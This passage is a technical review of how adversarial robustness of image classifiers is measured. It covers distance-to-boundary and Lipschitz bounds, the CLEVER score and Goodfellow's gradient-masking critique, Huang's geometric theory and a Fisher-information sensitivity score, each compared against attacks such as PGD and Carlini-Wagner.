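Their basic measure needs a model of the changes. For each input $x$, let $Q(\cdot \mid x)$ be a probability distribution over altered versions $x'$, such as the uniform distribution over all inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The basic robustness at $x$ is the probability that the altered input keeps its predicted class:

$$\rho(x) = Q\big(\{x' : \hat{k}(x') = \hat{k}(x)\} \,\big|\, x\big)$$

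Suppose the input is a single number, the predicted class changes 0.5 to its right, and the change to the input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The prediction then changes with probability 0.25, so $\rho = 0.75$.

For a score over the whole network, Tibo and colleagues apply an increasing function $H$ to $\rho$, weight each input by $G(x)$, and add up the results:

$$R = \int H(\rho(x))\, G(x)\, dx$$

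$H$ has two versions. The first leaves $\rho$ as it is, which gives the average chance of keeping the prediction. The second is 1 if $\rho = 1$ and 0 otherwise, so an input counts only if practically no change within the ball alters its class. In the example above, the two versions give 0.75 and 0.

Integrating the all-or-nothing version over all budgets gives the distance to the boundary. For example, an input at distance 0.5 counts as 1 for every budget up to 0.5 and as 0 for every larger budget, so the integral is 0.5. Stability under noise and distance to the boundary are therefore special cases of the same formula.

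On images, the two can differ enormously. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, lies at a distance of $0.1\varepsilon$ from a flat decision boundary, and we add random noise of Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$. The noise spreads over all the dimensions, so its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of about $\varepsilon/55$. Fewer than one random change in ten million crosses the boundary, although an attacker can cross it with a change a tenth of the maximum length. This helps to explain why the noise-trained network in the previous section did so well under noise and so badly under attack.

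The framework has an example for each of their three types of measure:

- For the classifier alone, it is the average distance to the boundary over every possible input, with equal weight for each. Almost every possible image looks like static, so this score mostly describes inputs that nobody will ever submit.
- With the distribution of inputs added, the same average, weighted by how often each input occurs, becomes an average over a sample of real images.
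- With the labels added too, the measure allows only changes that preserve the true class. A network then loses nothing for changing its answer when the alteration has really turned a 3 into an 8.

Even in the third type, nobody checks whether the network's original answer was right. The labels only determine which changes count.

Researchers must also choose whether the altered inputs have to be plausible data. Tibo and colleagues think allowing implausible inputs is more relevant to malicious attacks or large shifts in the data, while plausible ones may be enough for milder shifts, such as a change in which inputs people collect. The choice also matters to the disagreement about whether robustness conflicts with accuracy, because Tibo and colleagues cite one group that found a conflict only when attacks leave the data distribution.

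### The constant classifier

A network that labels every image "cat" has $\rho(x) = 1$ everywhere, so it gets the highest possible score for any choice of $Q$, $H$ and $G$. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* treats such a network as a reason to compare predictions with the true label. Tibo and colleagues accept the result and include it in their first postulate. They consider the constant network robust but inaccurate, and treat accuracy as a separate quantity.

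They then connect the two numbers. Let $\alpha$ be the network's accuracy on unaltered data, $\varepsilon$ the largest probability with which the alteration changes an input's true class, and $\delta$ the probability that it changes the network's prediction. (In this result, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are probabilities and have nothing to do with the budget or the perturbation.) Then

$$\text{accuracy on altered data} \ge \alpha - \varepsilon - \delta$$

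The proof uses the fact that if the network classifies the original input correctly, and neither the true class nor the prediction changes, then it also classifies the altered input correctly. The probability that at least one of these three conditions fails is at most $(1-\alpha) + \varepsilon + \delta$.

Suppose a network classifies 92% of clean images correctly, noise changes the true class of 1% of images, and the network changes its prediction on 5%. Its accuracy under noise is at least 92 − 1 − 5 = 86%. A constant network, which predicts the same class for every image, classifies 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and never changes its prediction. Under the same noise, its accuracy is only guaranteed to be at least 10 − 1 − 0 = 9%, even though it is perfectly robust.

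The changes can also be adversarial rather than random. If $Q$ puts all its probability on the one altered image that an attacker would choose, $\delta$ is the share of images on which the attack changes the prediction.

This answers the objection well, provided that nobody picks a network by its robustness number alone. That number loses some information. Suppose two networks both have 90% accuracy and change their prediction on 10% of images. In one, every change replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and accuracy falls to 80%. In the other, the changes affect only images the network already got wrong, and accuracy stays at 90% or rises. The formula guarantees 80% for both (with $\varepsilon = 0$), whereas the loss on the altered images would differ between them.

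### Margin divided by slope

The distance to the boundary has an exact formula when the classifier is linear. Each logit is then $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $j$ a rival, and write $g_j(x) = z_c(x) - z_j(x)$ for the margin between them. A change $\delta$ moves this margin to

$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + (w_c - w_j)\cdot\delta$$

and the rival overtakes the predicted class once the margin falls below zero. By the dual-norm argument behind the first-order form of adversarial risk, a change of size $\|\delta\|_p$ lowers the margin by at most $\|w_c - w_j\|_q \|\delta\|_p$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and the best direction achieves this. The distance to the nearest boundary is therefore

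$$\Delta_p(x) = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{\|w_c - w_j\|_q}$$

The vector $w_c - w_j$ is the gradient of the logit margin, so the distance is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient.

For the earlier logits (4, 2.5, 0), the margins over classes 2 and 3 are 1.5 and 4. If the gradients of these margins have norms 3 and 10, the distances to the boundaries are 0.5 and 0.4, so the boundary with class 3 is nearer even though class 2 has the higher score. A boundary can be close despite a large margin if the margin falls steeply. Doubling every logit leaves the distances unchanged because it doubles both the margins and their gradients.

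The distance is in the units of the input, so it can be used to compare two networks whose logits have quite different ranges. It is defined for a single input, and whether to average it over a data set or within each class is a separate decision.

In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, so the formula is only an approximation. DeepFool repeats the approximation until the prediction changes, which gives a change that works and therefore an upper bound on the distance. A lower bound needs the steepest slope that an attacker could meet on the way to the boundary. For a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, define

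$$L_j = \max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g_j(x')\|_q$$

This is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin, the fastest rate at which the margin can change inside the ball. It follows that

$$g_j(x+\delta) \ge g_j(x) - L_j\|\delta\|_p$$

for every change that stays inside the ball. The right-hand side is positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is below $g_j(x)/L_j$, so no smaller change can make class $j$ win. Over all rivals, the guaranteed radius is

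$$\beta = \min\Big\{\min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j},\; R\Big\}$$

The cap at $R$ is necessary because the constants hold only inside the ball. Weng and colleagues credit Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko with an earlier version for differentiable classifiers. Their own proof also covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and so are not differentiable at zero.

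Suppose the margin over class 2 is 1.5 and its gradient norm is 3 at the input but reaches a maximum of 5 within a radius of 1. The linear formula gives a distance of 0.5, and the guaranteed radius is 0.3. The true distance may be more or less than 0.5, depending on whether the slope rises or falls along the way, but it can't be less than 0.3.

### Finding the steepest slope

The formula for $\beta$ is simple but requires the Lipschitz constant $L_j$. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews six approaches to finding it, including power iteration for single linear layers, convex relaxation, integer programming for ReLU networks, and extreme value theory. The main concern here is whether an approach overestimates or underestimates the constant. An overestimate makes the radius smaller than necessary but still safe, while an underestimate can make it large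 enough that it may contain adversarial examples.

Power iteration finds the most a single layer can stretch a vector, and multiplying these values across layers gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This bound is often far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose the first of two linear layers multiplies coordinate A by 3 and coordinate B by 0.1, and the second multiplies A by 0.1 and B by 3. Each layer has a constant of 3, so the product is 9. Together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.3, so the bound is thirty times the true constant, and the certified radius is thirty times too small.

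Integer programming can find the exact Lipschitz constant of a small ReLU network, but the computation it needs grows too quickly for large ones. Convex relaxation solves an easier problem whose answer is never below the exact constant, though it still takes far more computation than multiplying the layer norms together.

Luo also studies how the Lipschitz constant changes during training and derives a result on its unbounded growth near convergence. The radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, and both can grow together, so growth in the constant alone doesn't mean that robustness is falling. The Lipschitz constant is therefore a poor robustness score without the margins.

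### How CLEVER works

CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, was Weng and colleagues' way of getting the steepest slope from random samples, at a cost that large image classifiers allow. For one input and one rival class $j$, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius $R$ around the input. Their experiments use $R = 5$.
2. Compute the gradient norm of the margin $g_j$ at each point by backpropagation, and keep only the largest.
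3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its upper limit, $\hat{a}$.
5. Divide the margin at the input by $\hat{a}$, and cap the answer at $R$.

For an untargeted score, the procedure runs once for every rival class and keeps the smallest result.

The fourth step is what separates CLEVER from simply taking the largest gradient seen so far, which would usually fall short of the true maximum. Extreme value theory describes the maximum of many independent samples. If its distribution settles down at all after suitable rescaling, it must belong to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit:

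$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a, \qquad G(y) = 1 \quad \text{for } y \ge a$$

The gradient norm can't exceed $L_j$ inside the ball, so Weng and colleagues use the fitted upper limit $\hat{a}$ as their estimate of $L_j$. They tested the fit on each image, and for nearly all images the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution. This supports the shape of the curve within the range of the samples, but it is weaker evidence about the upper limit, which lies beyond that range.

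An older method, which estimates the constant from the slopes between pairs of random points, did much worse. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it put the average distance to the least likely class at 9.9, although an attack had needed only 2.4. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the line between two random points is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the slope along it is far too small. CLEVER avoids this by computing the gradients themselves.

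However, the uniform samples almost never fall close to the input. In 3,072 dimensions, more than half the volume of a ball lies in the outermost 0.03% of its radius, so nearly all of the samples are about 5 units from the input. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the predictions of a CIFAR-10 network with an average $L_2$ perturbation of 0.195. A steep region that close to the input would count towards the true $L_j$, but the sampling would almost always miss it.

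### How the scores compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attacks on eleven networks. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance for that image, so a valid lower bound cannot exceed it. The selected results below are average $L_2$ distances for attacks towards a particular class.

| Network | Target class | Carlini–Wagner attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | least likely | 2.377 | 1.257 |
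| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | least likely | 0.836 | 0.156 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet | random | 0.595 | 0.466 |

Most of the average scores, including those in the first, third and fifth rows, are below the average change that the attack needed, as they should be. But in the second and fourth rows the average score is higher, so for at least some of those images the supposedly safe radius contained an adversarial example.

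The bounded ReLU result is especially hard to reconcile with Weng and colleagues' view that the higher scores of defended networks indicate greater resilience. A bounded ReLU caps each unit's output and was proposed as a defence. With it, the score rose by a factor of 2.6, but the attack needed almost exactly the same change to the input as before. The score may have risen because each unit's output is constant above the cap, which would make many of the sampled gradients small.

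They also checked individual images on three ImageNet networks. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the $L_2$ score exceeded the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack on at most 4% of images. For Inception-v3, it did so on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though usually by a fairly small amount. In the $L_\infty$ norm, the score never exceeded the attack distance, but the scores were so low that this test was easy to pass. For a random target, ResNet-50's average score was 0.002, while the better of two attacks found an average distance of 0.012.

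The method needed a moderate amount of computation. On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough, so Inception-v3 needed between 7 and 15 minutes for each pair of image and target class.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Attacks overestimate the distance to the decision boundary when they fail to find the smallest change that crosses it, often because of gradient masking. Within months of CLEVER's publication, Ian Goodfellow argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate this distance too. He also objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its score is not guaranteed to be one.

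His example takes an ordinary, undefended network and rounds its inputs first, with a staircase function:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

With $c = 255$, this rounds each pixel to one of the levels that a digital image uses anyway, so it barely affects the network's predictions. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so a randomly chosen point lands on a flat part with probability one, and every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero. The estimate of the steepest slope is then zero too, and the score rises to its cap, the best possible value, even for a network that an attacker can fool with a tiny change.

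CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz continuous functions, and the staircase isn't one, because its jumps have no finite slope. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a narrow, steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. Its Lipschitz constant is huge, but as the ramps get narrower, the chance that any sample lands on one approaches zero.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and CLEVER draws 512,000 points, so about 1.6 billion coordinate values could land on a ramp. To keep the chance of a hit below 1%, the ramps must take up less than about six parts in a trillion of each step. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are too far apart to represent a ramp that narrow, so in 32-bit arithmetic the example that satisfies the theorem turns back into the staircase.

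Goodfellow argues that no real network meets the theorem's conditions, because a computer rounds every number and so, strictly speaking, every function it computes is either constant or has jumps. His concern is that rounding can sometimes erase gradients, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates and its slope rounds to zero, and CLEVER can't detect this. He doesn't claim that rounding ruins every score, but someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have disappeared.

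### The reply, and what it leaves open

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answered by going around the staircase. Their tool is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique that other researchers had developed to attack masked networks. The rounded input $h(x)$ is close to $x$, so BPDA applies the rounding when computing the network's output but ignores it when computing the gradient:

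$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \approx \nabla_{\hat{x}} f(\hat{x}) \quad \text{at } \hat{x} = h(x)$$

The sampled gradients are then those of the network behind the staircase.

They tested this on a 121-layer network for ImageNet with two input transformations that mask gradients: cutting each colour channel from eight bits to three, and JPEG compression. With BPDA, the average scores were 19% to 28% lower than for the network without the transformations, depending on the transformation and the target class, so masking had not inflated them. But the paper doesn't report separate attack distances for the transformed networks, so it's hard to know whether the lower scores were accurate.

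The rest of the reply answers Goodfellow less completely. Weng and colleagues point out that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax can't make the gradient vanish. That doesn't help if the saturated units are inside the network, as in Goodfellow's example. They also link his concern to attackers who can't see inside the network and must estimate gradients from small differences in its output, whereas CLEVER uses backpropagation. But his argument applies to backpropagation too, because backpropagating through a staircase function also gives a gradient of zero.

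The strongest point in CLEVER's defense is that it is meant for network designers, who know whether their own network contains a rounding step and can replace it. This answers the staircase objection but does not address unintentional gradient masking, which a designer might not know about.

BPDA also makes the score describe the network without its rounding step, while the attacker faces the network with that step. Weng and colleagues call this score the network's "intrinsic" robustness. Rounding to 255 levels makes little difference. With three bits there are only eight levels, so many small changes leave the rounded image unchanged, while others move a pixel by a whole level. A lower bound for the network without rounding is then no longer a lower bound for the network with it.

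The same paper adds a second-order version of CLEVER for smooth networks. It uses the slope at the input itself and a limit on how fast the slope can change. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, $b$ the gradient norm at $x$, and $a$ the largest norm of the margin's matrix of second derivatives inside the ball. A change of size $t$ lowers the margin by at most $bt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, and setting this equal to $\gamma$ gives the radius

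$$t = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a}$$

In the earlier example, with a margin of 1.5 and a slope of 3 that could reach 5 within a radius of 1, $a = 2$ gives a radius of 0.44 instead of 0.3. In practice, the second-order score was not consistently higher than the original. On a CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, the second-order score averaged 0.036 and the original 0.049, while the attack needed a perturbation of 0.264. When the target was the runner-up class, the second-order score was higher for 82% of images. The second-order score also relies on random sampling to estimate $a$, so it can still be too high if the samples miss a steep region.

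The two sides partly agree. Goodfellow allows that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if the user knows what is masking the gradients and removes it, and Weng and colleagues still describe their score as an estimate. Neither paper gives a general test for hidden masking, and the Inception-v3 results show that the score can be too high even on a network with no masking defence. The practical remedy is to run a strong attack as well. An attack that succeeds inside the estimated radius proves that the score is too high for that image. A failed attack doesn't prove the score right, since the same masking may have both blocked the attack and inflated the score.

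None of this counts against defining robustness as the distance to the boundary. The staircase with 255 levels moves the boundary by at most about one level per pixel, so it hardly changes the true distance, but it does change how easily that distance can be measured. Tibo and colleagues make this distinction in their second postulate.

### Where failures lie, and whether an attack can reach them

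*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) bases its theory on the distinction between where a small change could make the network fail and whether a given procedure can find that change.

Huang assumes that realistic inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension $m$ inside the much larger space of possible inputs, with a probability distribution $\mu$ over it. Each point $x$ on the surface has an "escape energy" $\phi(x)$, the smallest change that takes it to the boundary. If the size of a change is a norm and every path is open to the attacker, $\phi(x)$ is the distance to the boundary. The vulnerable mass at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of the data with $\phi(x) \le \varepsilon$. If the data is restricted to correctly classified inputs, as Huang suggests, the vulnerable mass is the share of them that an ideal attacker could get misclassified within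 that budget.

Next comes the growth of this mass as the budget rises. Huang divides the data surface into regions with similar local geometry. Within one region, raising the budget from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + t$ adds a share of the data proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$t^{\,(m-d)/\beta}$$

Here $d$ is the number of directions along the surface in which $\phi$ is constant to first order, and $\beta$ is the power at which $\phi$ rises in the remaining directions (1 for linear, 2 for quadratic). In the ordinary case, $d = m - 1$ and $\beta = 1$, so the exponent is 1 and doubling a small increase in the budget doubles the newly vulnerable share.

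If $\phi$ rises like a parabola instead, the exponent is 1/2. Making the budget increase a hundred times smaller then reduces the amount of data it exposes only tenfold. Huang expects values of $\beta$ above 1, for example, at points where the boundary only touches the data surface or in regions where the network's scores are nearly flat. Robust accuracy just below such a budget would be a poor predictor of the accuracy just above it.

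The second half of the theory deals with attacks, which leave the data surface and move through the full input space using whatever local information is available, such as the gradient of a loss. Huang measures an attack's progress by the escape energy that remains. Suppose the attack always moves within an angle $\Theta$ of the direction in which the remaining energy falls fastest, and the energy falls at a rate of at least $s$ in that direction. A path of length $\ell$ then lowers the remaining energy by at least $s\,\ell\cos\Theta$.

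In the ideal case, with Euclidean distance, no detours and $s = 1$, the change the attack finds is at most $1/\cos\Theta$ times the smallest successful one. This bound is twice the smallest change when $\Theta$ is 60 degrees and nearly six times at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees the guarantee disappears, and the attack may stop far from a boundary that is close to the input. Huang's general result adds constants for detours and for other ways of measuring size.

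A loss can guide the attacker, but it isn't part of the definition of $\phi$ or the vulnerable mass. Changing the attack's loss can change how much of the vulnerability an evaluator finds, as it did in Bai and colleagues' experiments, without changing how much there is. Goodfellow's staircase has the same effect because it removes the local information and leaves the boundary almost where it was.

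Huang also considers neighbouring inputs, whose distances to the boundary can't differ by more than the distance between the inputs. An attack can still move two neighbours along different sequences of directions. A fixed budget may then be enough for one and too small for the other, even though they are almost equally vulnerable. Attack success can therefore vary more erratically across similar inputs than their distances to the boundary do.

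The separation is incomplete. Huang defines $\phi$ as the smallest change over the paths that the chosen attack mechanism allows, so a mechanism that allows fewer paths can raise it. Unless the definition allows every path, this conflicts with Tibo and colleagues' rule that robustness must not depend on the tool used to assess it. The results also rest on about a dozen assumptions about the smoothness of the boundary, the data and the attack's paths, which would be hard to check for a trained network. Huang describes the scope as structural rather than algorithmic, and getting a value of $\phi$ for a large image classifier still requires an attack or a Lipschitz bound.

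## The case for measuring the output distribution and the features

Some researchers avoid both attacks and Lipschitz bounds by computing a statistic at the data points. Such statistics include how quickly the predicted probabilities change there, how tightly each class's features cluster, and how much the highest class score exceeds the second highest.

### How fast the predicted probabilities change

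Zhang and colleagues start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Write $p_k(x)$ for the predicted probability of class $k$ at input $x$. When the input changes by $\delta$, the divergence between the old and new predictions is

$$\text{KL}(\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) \log \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}$$

It is zero at $\delta = 0$ and never negative, so it has a minimum there and no first-order term. For small changes the quadratic term dominates. With $s_k = \nabla_x \log p_k$ for the gradient of each log-probability, it gives

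$$\text{KL}(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta, \qquad F(x) = \sum_k p_k\, s_k s_k^\top$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its derivatives here are with respect to the input, whereas statisticians usually take them with respect to a model's parameters. For an input change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$, the divergence is largest along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$, where it is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues score a network by averaging either $\lambda$ or $1/\lambda$ over a data set. Lower is better for $\lambda$, and higher is better for $1/\lambda$.

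The matrix has a simple form in terms of the logits. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of logit $k$ with respect to the input, which is row $k$ of the Jacobian $J$. Softmax gives $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and differentiating this yields

$$\nabla_x \log p_k = g_k - \bar{g}, \qquad \bar{g} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\, g_j$$

Putting this into the definition of $F$ produces a covariance matrix:

$$F = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k (g_k - \bar{g})(g_k - \bar{g})^\top = J^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

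$F$ measures how much the logit gradients differ, with each class weighted by its probability. If moving the input in some direction raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change and $F$ is zero in that direction.

With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the first and $w = g_1 - g_2$ the gradient of the logit difference. The formula reduces to $F = p(1-p)\,ww^\top$, whose largest eigenvalue is

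$$\lambda = p(1-p)\,\|w\|^2$$

This uses the same ingredients as the distance to the boundary, which for a linear classifier is the margin divided by $\|w\|$. They enter in another way, though, and the two measures can disagree. Take two inputs to two linear classifiers:

- Input A has $p = 0.5$ and $\|w\| = 1$, so $\lambda = 0.25$. It lies exactly on the boundary, and the smallest push can change its class.
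- Input B has $p = 0.9$ and $\|w\| = 2$, so $\lambda = 0.36$. Its distance to the boundary is 1.1.

The eigenvalue makes B the more fragile input, because its probabilities change faster. Someone who cares about the predicted class would say the opposite.

The quadratic approximation also gets worse as the input approaches the decision boundary. A two-class linear classifier with a margin of 4 gives its predicted class a probability of 0.982. Moving the input to the boundary produces a KL divergence of 0.60, but the quadratic formula gives only 0.14, because the probabilities change much faster as the margin shrinks. Zhang and colleagues measured the approximation error on their own networks and found it small, below 0.002 on CIFAR-10. However, they don't state how they chose the perturbations, and random ones hardly change the output of most networks, while a successful attack has to change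 it a lot.

### The logarithm in the definition

No true label appears in $F$ and nobody has to run an attack. But $-\log p_k$ is the cross-entropy loss for an input whose label is $k$, so the definition of $F$ also reads

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(x)}\Big[\nabla_x \ell_{\text{CE}}(y, z(x))\, \nabla_x \ell_{\text{CE}}(y, z(x))^\top\Big]$$

$F$ is the expected squared gradient of the log-loss, where the label $y$ is drawn from the network's own predicted distribution.

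For input B, the drawn label is the predicted class with probability 0.9, which gives a loss gradient of norm 0.2, and the other class with probability 0.1, which gives a norm of 1.8. The expected squared norm is $0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 3.24 = 0.36$, the same as the eigenvalue from before. The less likely label contributes nine tenths of this. If the predicted class is correct, loss sensitivity uses only the gradient of norm 0.2.

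The Fisher measure is by definition a statistic of the model, but it is also closely related to a loss-dependent measure, the Wasserstein sensitivity $\Upsilon$ of Bartl and colleagues. For $p = 2$ and cross-entropy, $\Upsilon^2$ is the average squared length of the loss gradient under the true labels. If the true labels occurred with the probabilities that the network predicts, $\Upsilon^2$ would equal the average sum of the eigenvalues of $F$.

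Several other ways of comparing distributions, including the reversed KL divergence and the Hellinger distance, give the same matrix as the KL divergence up to a constant factor, but the Brier score doesn't. Measuring the change in output by half the squared distance between the probability vectors changes the two-class eigenvalue to $2p^2(1-p)^2\|w\|^2$. Input A then scores 0.125 and input B 0.065, so A becomes the more fragile of the two. The choice of scoring rule can therefore reverse a comparison even when the calculation uses no true label.

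The factor $p(1-p)$ is also why Zhang and colleagues prefer their measure to plain gradient norms. They regard confident predictions as stable and uncertain ones as easy to flip with a small change. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, but a network can also lower its score by becoming more confident without moving any decision boundary.

### Computing the largest eigenvalue

Zhang and colleagues resized their images to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 input values. Written out in full, $F$ would have about 22.7 billion entries for every image. Nobody needs to write it out, because it is built from only $K$ gradients. Put the vectors $\nabla_x \log p_k$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$, and the probabilities on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$. Then

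$$F = Q\Lambda Q^\top \quad \text{has the same largest eigenvalue as} \quad \Lambda^{1/2} Q^\top Q \Lambda^{1/2}$$

The matrix on the right is only $K \times K$, so for ten classes it has 100 entries. With many classes, power iteration is quicker than a full eigenvalue calculation. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by $F$ until the vector lines up with the leading eigenvector. In a test on random matrices with 100,000 input dimensions, the full calculation took 0.0016 seconds for 10 classes and 30 seconds for 10,000 classes, while power iteration took 1.35 seconds for 10,000.

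These timings leave out computing the gradients. The direct method needs one gradient per class, so it needs a hundred per image on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For an 18-layer ResNet on 500 CIFAR-100 images, the Fisher score took about three times as long as each of the two attacks it was meant to avoid. For a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that splits an image into patches and processes them with attention layers, it took 1.3 and 1.8 times as long. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowness to limited graphics memory, which forced them to use small batches. The structure makes the score feasible to compute on large inputs, but so far not faster than an attack.

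They also offer a version for networks whose gradients are unavailable, such as a model behind a commercial interface. It picks a random direction $u$ and estimates the slope of $\log p_k$ along $u$ from the difference between its values at $x + hu$ and $x - hu$, for a small $h$. It repeats this for many directions and keeps the largest value of $u^\top F u$.

In 150,528 dimensions, however, a random direction is almost never close to the worst one. The estimate was 0.0056 instead of 5.95 for a network trained on chest X-rays, and 0.0032 instead of 0.73 for one trained on CIFAR-100. The two networks were still ranked in the right order, but the first estimate was about 1,060 times too small and the second about 230 times. Because the errors can differ this much, two networks with similar scores could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

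### Ranking architectures from upper bounds

Can the design of a network tell us how robust it will be before anyone trains it? Zhang and colleagues try to answer this by bounding the eigenvalue with the Jacobian's norm:

$$\lambda \le 2 \max_k p_k(1-p_k)\, \|J\|_2^2$$

The main theorem omits the factor of 2, but its proof includes it, and the inequality can fail without it. The Jacobian's norm is at most the product of the individual layers' norms. ReLU units and max pooling have a norm of 1, so the convolutional and fully connected layers cause most of the amplification.

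This gives a formula for each of four image architectures. VGG16 is a plain stack of layers. ResNet18 adds each block's input to its output, and DenseNet121 feeds each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. ViT-B-16 is a standard-size Vision Transformer. In the table, $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices and $h$ is the number of attention heads. The last column is a simple check, computed with every weight norm set to 1, eight heads, and the depths that Zhang and colleagues state.

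| Architecture | Upper bound on the Jacobian's norm | Value if every weight norm is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | $\prod_i \lVert W_i \rVert \prod_j \lVert U_j \rVert$ | 1 |
| ResNet18 | $\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert W \rVert \lVert U \rVert \prod_l (1 + \lVert W_{l,1} \rVert \lVert W_{l,2} \rVert)$ | 2,048 |
| ViT-B-16 | $\prod_l (1 + \sqrt{h} \max_i \lVert W_i^V \rVert \lVert W^O \rVert + \lVert W_{l1} \rVert \lVert W_{l2} \rVert)$ | about $1.6 \times 10^8$ |
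| DenseNet121 | $\lVert W_L \rVert \prod_k (1 + \lVert W_k \rVert)$ | about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ |

Zhang and colleagues use these formulas to rank four architectures from least to most robust: DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. They present the ranking as a trend based on upper bounds and warn that the order may differ in practice because of the trained weights, the data and errors in the estimates.

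The caveat should be stronger. Their order follows the number of layers or blocks they count for each architecture (59, 16, 12 and 12), but the size of a product also depends on the size of its factors. With equal weight norms, the plain product for VGG16 is the smallest of the four, and the transformer's bound is far larger than ResNet18's. Any other order needs an assumption about the weights, which come from training, not from the architecture.

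Even a correct order of the bounds wouldn't show which network is less sensitive, because a network whose sensitivity is at most 100 may still be less sensitive than one whose sensitivity is at most 10. The idea is more plausible within a single design. ResNet34 uses the same blocks as ResNet18 but more of them, and its average $1/\lambda$ was lower, at 3.2 against 9.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 against 1.29 on MNIST.

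### How the Fisher score compared with attacks

The experiments cover these four architectures and six data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet and a collection of chest X-rays. Zhang and colleagues estimated each score from 500 images and compared it with the success rates of two attacks, 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

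The first experiment tested whether the Fisher score changes with adversarial training. Training a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 on images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered the average $\lambda$ by 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82. The success rate of the same attack fell by a similar 68%, from 93.6% to 29.6%. But PGD still succeeded on 86.7% of images, only about 13% less often than before. Judged by PGD, the training barely helped, and the Fisher score overstated the improvement.

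The next test compared the four architectures on CIFAR-10, all after adversarial training with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Network | Average λ | Average 1/λ | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

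VGG16 scores best in every column, although the theoretical ranking placed it second from last. Zhang and colleagues still call the trend largely consistent with theory, because DenseNet121 has the worst Fisher scores and ViT-B-16 has some of the better ones. However, ViT-B-16 was the least robust model under PGD.

The abstract claims a strong correlation with adversarial vulnerability, but the paper doesn't give a coefficient for it. Computed from the table, the rank correlation between average $\lambda$ and attack success is 0.8 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.4 for PGD. With only four networks, one in six random orderings would reach at least 0.8. Both figures also assume that attack success ranks the networks correctly. The paper's reported coefficients, between 0.80 and 0.95, compare the Fisher score with a Lipschitz-based score image by image. Both scores come from the same Jacobian,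 so one would expect them to be highly correlated.

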